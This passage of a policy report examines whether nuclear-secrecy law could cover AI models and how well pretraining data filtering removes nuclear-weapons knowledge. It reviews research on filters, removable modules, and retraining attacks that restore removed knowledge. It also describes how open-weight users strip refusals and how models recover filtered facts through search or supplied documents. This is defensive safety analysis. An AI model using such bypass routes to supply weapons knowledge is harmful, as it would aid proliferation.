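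Zhang and Henderson distinguish between a model's output and the model itself. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and can block certain answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. But users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If they could retrieve secret information from its parameters, the model, or at least the parameters responsible, might have been secret from the moment training encoded the information.

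Most developers don't intend to injure the United States, but the offence also covers people with "reason to believe" that someone will use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren seemed to assume the magazine had such reason once he was persuaded that its article could do harm. They think the government could argue the same about developers, especially those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks.

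If a court accepted this argument, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could demand information from a developer, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block a release. State laws on the same subject might be invalid, because the Act may give the federal government exclusive control.

Each step can be challenged. Judge Warren's preliminary order doesn't bind other courts, and the rules on classifying private work would still apply. Someone can also give a general warning that models may one day be dangerous without knowing that a particular answer contains a secret.

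The argument about parameters is especially uncertain. It may be impossible to say which parameters hold a given fact. A model might also work out a secret it had never memorised. If being able to derive a secret made a model secret, it would be hard to explain why a physics code shouldn't be secret too.

A developer could also rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects text a model generates but not the model's parameters. But they regard limits on releasing open models as a form of *prior restraint*, in which the government blocks publication in advance. American courts rarely allow this, although Judge Warren did.

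Even if the law applies, a company has to ask the government to find out whether its model has produced a secret, and the answer may confirm the secret. The NNSA's list of warning signs avoids part of this problem, because Anthropic can use it to flag conversations without learning which answers are correct. But the arrangement covers one large company, and Zhang and Henderson worry that smaller developers have no clear way to get similar help. They want the government to publish thresholds and a process for testing, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

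They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. They write that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on what people do with the information.

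## Removing nuclear weapons texts from training data

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it on release, but can choose beforehand what text to train it on. *Data filtering* means removing chosen texts from a model's training data before training. The Frontier Model Forum lists removing information from models among the possible safeguards for nuclear security, but says in a footnote that how well this works is an open research question.

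### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the most detailed public experiment, which concerned biology. To define the unwanted material, they used a language model to pick out 6,178 specialist terms from 24,453 research papers on subjects close to biological weapons. A simple program then searched about 400 million documents for these terms. Roughly 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.

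A classifier can then examine the remaining documents and estimate the probability that each one is unwanted. The developer sets a threshold and removes everything above it. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very cautious threshold of about 1 percent, which removed 5 percent of the documents for the last stage of training, compared with 2 percent at a threshold of 50 percent. They trained models from scratch on what was left and tested both the knowledge they wanted to remove and the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed.

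Three other models could answer nearly a third of the test's multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions.

The unwanted material is harder to define for nuclear weapons. The people who know which public texts are accurate aren't allowed to say so, and an official list of texts to remove would show readers which ones matter. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that co-led the biology experiment, explains that the team could be fairly open because the knowledge it removed was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, though it still didn't release the removed documents. A nuclear filter would have to be more secret, and could perhaps be built from something like the list of warning signs that the NNSA shared with Anthropic.

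### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a million documents, 1,000 of which contain unwanted details about weapons. A keyword list flags 98 percent of the unwanted documents and 8 percent of the harmless ones. The developer can remove everything flagged or pass it to a classifier. At a low threshold, the classifier removes 95 percent of the unwanted documents it receives and 10 percent of the harmless ones. At a high threshold, it removes 70 percent of the unwanted documents and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

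| Filter | Unwanted documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 20 | 79,920 |
| Keywords, then classifier at a low threshold | 69 | 7,992 |
| Keywords, then classifier at a high threshold | 314 | 799 |

The low threshold removes less than 1 percent of the harmless documents, but those documents aren't a random sample. If 20,000 of the harmless documents are about reactors, nuclear history or arms control, and 6,000 of the 7,992 removed documents come from that group, the training data loses 30 percent of its harmless nuclear texts.

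The 69 unwanted documents left in may also matter, because the same facts appear in many texts. If 50 unwanted documents state the same fact, and the filter independently misses each with a probability of 6.9 percent, the chance that at least one gets through is 97 percent, compared with 6.9 percent if only one document states it. Filtering is therefore worst at removing widely copied facts, which are also the easiest to find in a library.

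A model may not learn a fact reliably from one document, but larger models tend to need fewer examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

### What filtering achieved in biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model learns to predict. The unfiltered model got 43 percent of the remaining multiple-choice questions right, and the two main filtered models got 34 and 35 percent. On a harder version, in which the models didn't see the options together, the unfiltered model got 36 percent and the filtered models got 24 and 27 percent, about the level of guessing. Average scores on general knowledge barely changed, from 56.1 percent in the unfiltered model to 55.5 percent in one filtered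 model and 57.9 percent in the other.

The filtered models also resisted later retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. That is more than ten times as much as models had withstood when their safeguards were added after the main training. But it is only about 0.05 percent of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably work better than theirs, so the result is more reassuring about amateurs than about governments.

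In another test, the researchers added papers they had rewritten to contain false biology. They expected this to make the models more ignorant, but it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because knowing the vocabulary made guessing easier. Removing accurate texts about weapons but leaving false ones in might therefore protect less than expected.

### The study that included nuclear text

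Anthropic's researchers built a single filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that it reduced a model's score on questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing fell by a third. Its scores on harmless tasks did not drop significantly.

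The model knew only about 12 percent of the answers before filtering and 8 percent afterwards, assuming it guessed at random when it didn't know. This is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows most of the answers. The study also gives no separate score for nuclear questions. Its closest check for side effects covered only chemistry and biology, so it could have missed damage to the model's knowledge of reactors.

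The study also found that a classifier can do well on a test but fail in use. The team's most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they tried prompting a model to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapon questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real ones. Anthropic had similar trouble with its classifier for live conversations about nuclear topics, because real conversations were often ambiguous in ways the artificial examples had missed.

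### Removing passages, or parts of the model

Filters can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than removing documents. Both methods worked better on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering would suit nuclear history, where a long book may contain only a page of technical detail.

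Other researchers train on all the text but confine the unwanted knowledge to parameters they can remove. When the training program reaches a text labelled as biology, for example, it adjusts only a small set of parameters reserved for that subject. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero. A biology text that the labelling misses does less harm than one that a filter misses, because once the reserved parameters have specialised, training on the text mostly adjusts those parameters too.

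In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology articles from Wikipedia, using a model with 254 million parameters. The model resisted retraining in biology as well as a strictly filtered model did, and seven times as well as a model from which they had tried to erase biology after training. The method increased the computing needed to learn general knowledge by about 5 or 6 percent.

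Of these experiments, only *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nuclear text separately. Its 800-million-parameter model had removable modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The nuclear texts were physics papers, some of them from the Department of Energy's public research repository. When every text had a label, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. When half the labels were missing, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training. The modular model did only as well as an ordinary model after 60 percent, so it had kept less of the unwanted knowledge.

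These figures measure how well a model predicts physics papers. They don't show whether the model could help anyone with a weapon.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by using a model's main training to make it worse on unwanted text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

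| Experiment | Subject removed | Parameters | Nuclear content |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Four types of weapon together | Not stated | In the filter, but with no separate score |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | None |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, and in another test Spanish | 8 to 254 million | None |
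| Roland and colleagues | Four subjects, each with its own module | 50 million to 5 billion | Nuclear physics papers |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | None |

All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Companies filter their data too but say little about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI reused an existing filter for all four types of weapon when it trained its 2025 open-weight model, with an emphasis on biology. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Reflection filtered personal data and sexual content from the training data for its Beam model, and says it will add detection tailored to individual harms later.

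### The texts are still on the web

Filtering changes what a model has memorised, but the removed texts are still in libraries and on websites. To test whether this matters, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a research paper. A filtered model answered well when it was given the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in models with removable parts. How much this weakness matters depends on how people access the model.

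Filtering probably helps least when a hosted model has a search tool, because the model can look up what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would offer limited uplift anyway, since people could use the search tool themselves. That is true only of people who know what to search for and can understand what they find, and a model may help with both. More direct options include blocking certain pages from the search tool or running a classifier on the conversation.

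Users of a hosted model without search have to supply the documents themselves. Someone who has the right paper can paste it in and ask for an explanation. Someone who doesn't know which paper to look for gets much less help, because a filtered model may also be unable to supply the specialist term needed to find it. Filtering therefore hinders beginners most, and they are also the least likely to obtain fissile material. It also affects only requests that get past the company's other safeguards, so if those stop 95 percent of harmful requests, filtering can make a difference to at most the other 5 percent.

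When people run an open-weight model privately, they can remove its refusals and use it without a classifier, so filtering could affect every request. The case for filtering is strongest here, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes it as promising for open-weight models. But users can supply documents here too, or connect the model to a search tool. Anyone who has collected the removed texts already has much of the open literature, and the model's contribution is to help them read it. Users could also choose an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability. That option will become less attractive as older models fall behind, but only if most developers filter their new ones.

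A government with its own physicists and technical library would lose very little in any of the three cases.

### Memory and reasoning

Some kinds of help depend on what a model has memorised, and others on general skills it would learn from almost any large collection of text. No known experiment has separated the two for nuclear subjects, so the table is only a reasoned guess.

| Kind of help | What it mainly depends on | Likely effect of filtering |
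|---|---|---|
| Answering a technical question without sources | Memorised text | Large |
| Suggesting a search term or a document | Memorised text | Large without search, smaller with it |
| Choosing between conflicting accounts | Both | Moderate |
| Writing and correcting a simulation program | General mathematics and programming | Small |
| Explaining or translating a document the user supplies | General language skills | Small |
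| Planning a theft | General reasoning and details of the site | Small |

The rows with small effects include much of the help that a model can give and a library can't. The search-term row matters because the Livermore physicists found that asking the right questions was a major part of their problem. A filtered model might be no better at identifying those questions than the physicists were when they started.

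A model trained without nuclear weapons texts might still work out what they contain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, and cites evidence that models can infer general knowledge from scattered information. The designers at Los Alamos worked out their designs with no literature on nuclear weapons to read. They relied on general physics, which no developer would remove from a useful model, but they also had experiments, which a model lacks.

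An uplift trial could test this more directly by giving people a filtered or an unfiltered model, each with and without search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *k*, the chance of reaching an adequate design, is 0.3 without a model and 0.6 with an unfiltered one. If *k* is 0.45 with a filtered model and no search, filtering has removed half the uplift. If adding search raises *k* to 0.58, filtering has removed only a fifteenth of it.

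### Who else needs the texts

Nuclear weapons and reactors both involve the splitting of uranium and plutonium nuclei and the movement of neutrons, so a keyword list for one will flag many texts about the other. The biology filter had the same problem. Its keywords included ordinary scientific terms such as "bioinformatics" and "viral evolution", and in one test only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were ones the researchers wanted to remove. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

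A narrow filter would leave more reactor physics in the training data, but might be less effective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer may therefore have to choose between removing a large part of nuclear science and keeping much of what it wanted to remove.

Some people need the weapons texts themselves. Inspectors have to recognise signs of a weapons programme in purchases and technical reports. Arms-control analysts need to judge whether a government's claims are plausible, and historians work from the declassified documents a filter would target. A reporter who finds a supposed bomb recipe, as the Times correspondent did in Kabul, might ask a model whether it is a hoax, and a model trained without the weapons literature would be less able to answer correctly.

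A developer might not notice this damage, because nuclear questions make up a tiny part of general tests. To find it, the developer would have to test the model separately on reactor safety, inspection, history and arms control, as O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on harmless biology.

Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A model apparently doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to decline questions about it.

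Removable modules could reduce what legitimate users lose. With four modules that can be switched on or off separately, one training run gives 16 versions of a model, so a company could offer inspectors the version that includes nuclear physics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models, in which the company trains a filtered model and gives trusted users access to a database of the missing texts. Either way, someone has to decide whom to trust. An inspector with an official employer would probably qualify, but a self-taught historian like the truck driver John Coster-Mullen might not.

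### Is filtering worth doing here?

Supporters of filtering present it as one safeguard among several. It takes little computing power, keeps working after users remove a model's refusals, and doesn't depend on recognising a harmful request. It could also remove rare details that are public but hard to find, which a beginner might otherwise get by asking the model. Even if filtering doesn't stop everyone, it is useful if it leads some beginners to give up early.

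The case against removing these texts rests on features of the nuclear field. Widely copied physics would survive most filters and is easy to find anyway. Secret test data was probably never in the training data. That leaves texts that are public, detailed and rarely copied, which officials can't openly identify. Even complete removal would affect only *k*, and people who think scarce material is the main barrier would expect that to change the danger very little. As an alternative, the Frontier Model Forum mentions that the nuclear industry could limit the sensitive information it publishes. That would keep new details from human readers and search tools as well as future models, but it would make it harder for the public to hold the industry to account, and it couldn't withdraw documents that people have already copied.

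On present evidence, a narrow filter for detailed weapons texts seems reasonable for an open-weight model, because few other safeguards last once the weights are public. Removing all nuclear physics would be hard to justify, because it would hurt many legitimate users and do little to stop the groups most likely to have fissile material. For a hosted model with search, controls on the search tool are probably a better use of effort than filtering.

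Any nuclear filter would also need to be tested in languages other than English, because the open nuclear literature includes reports in many languages. O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English-language collection with English keywords, and it isn't clear how well their method extends to other languages or to images.
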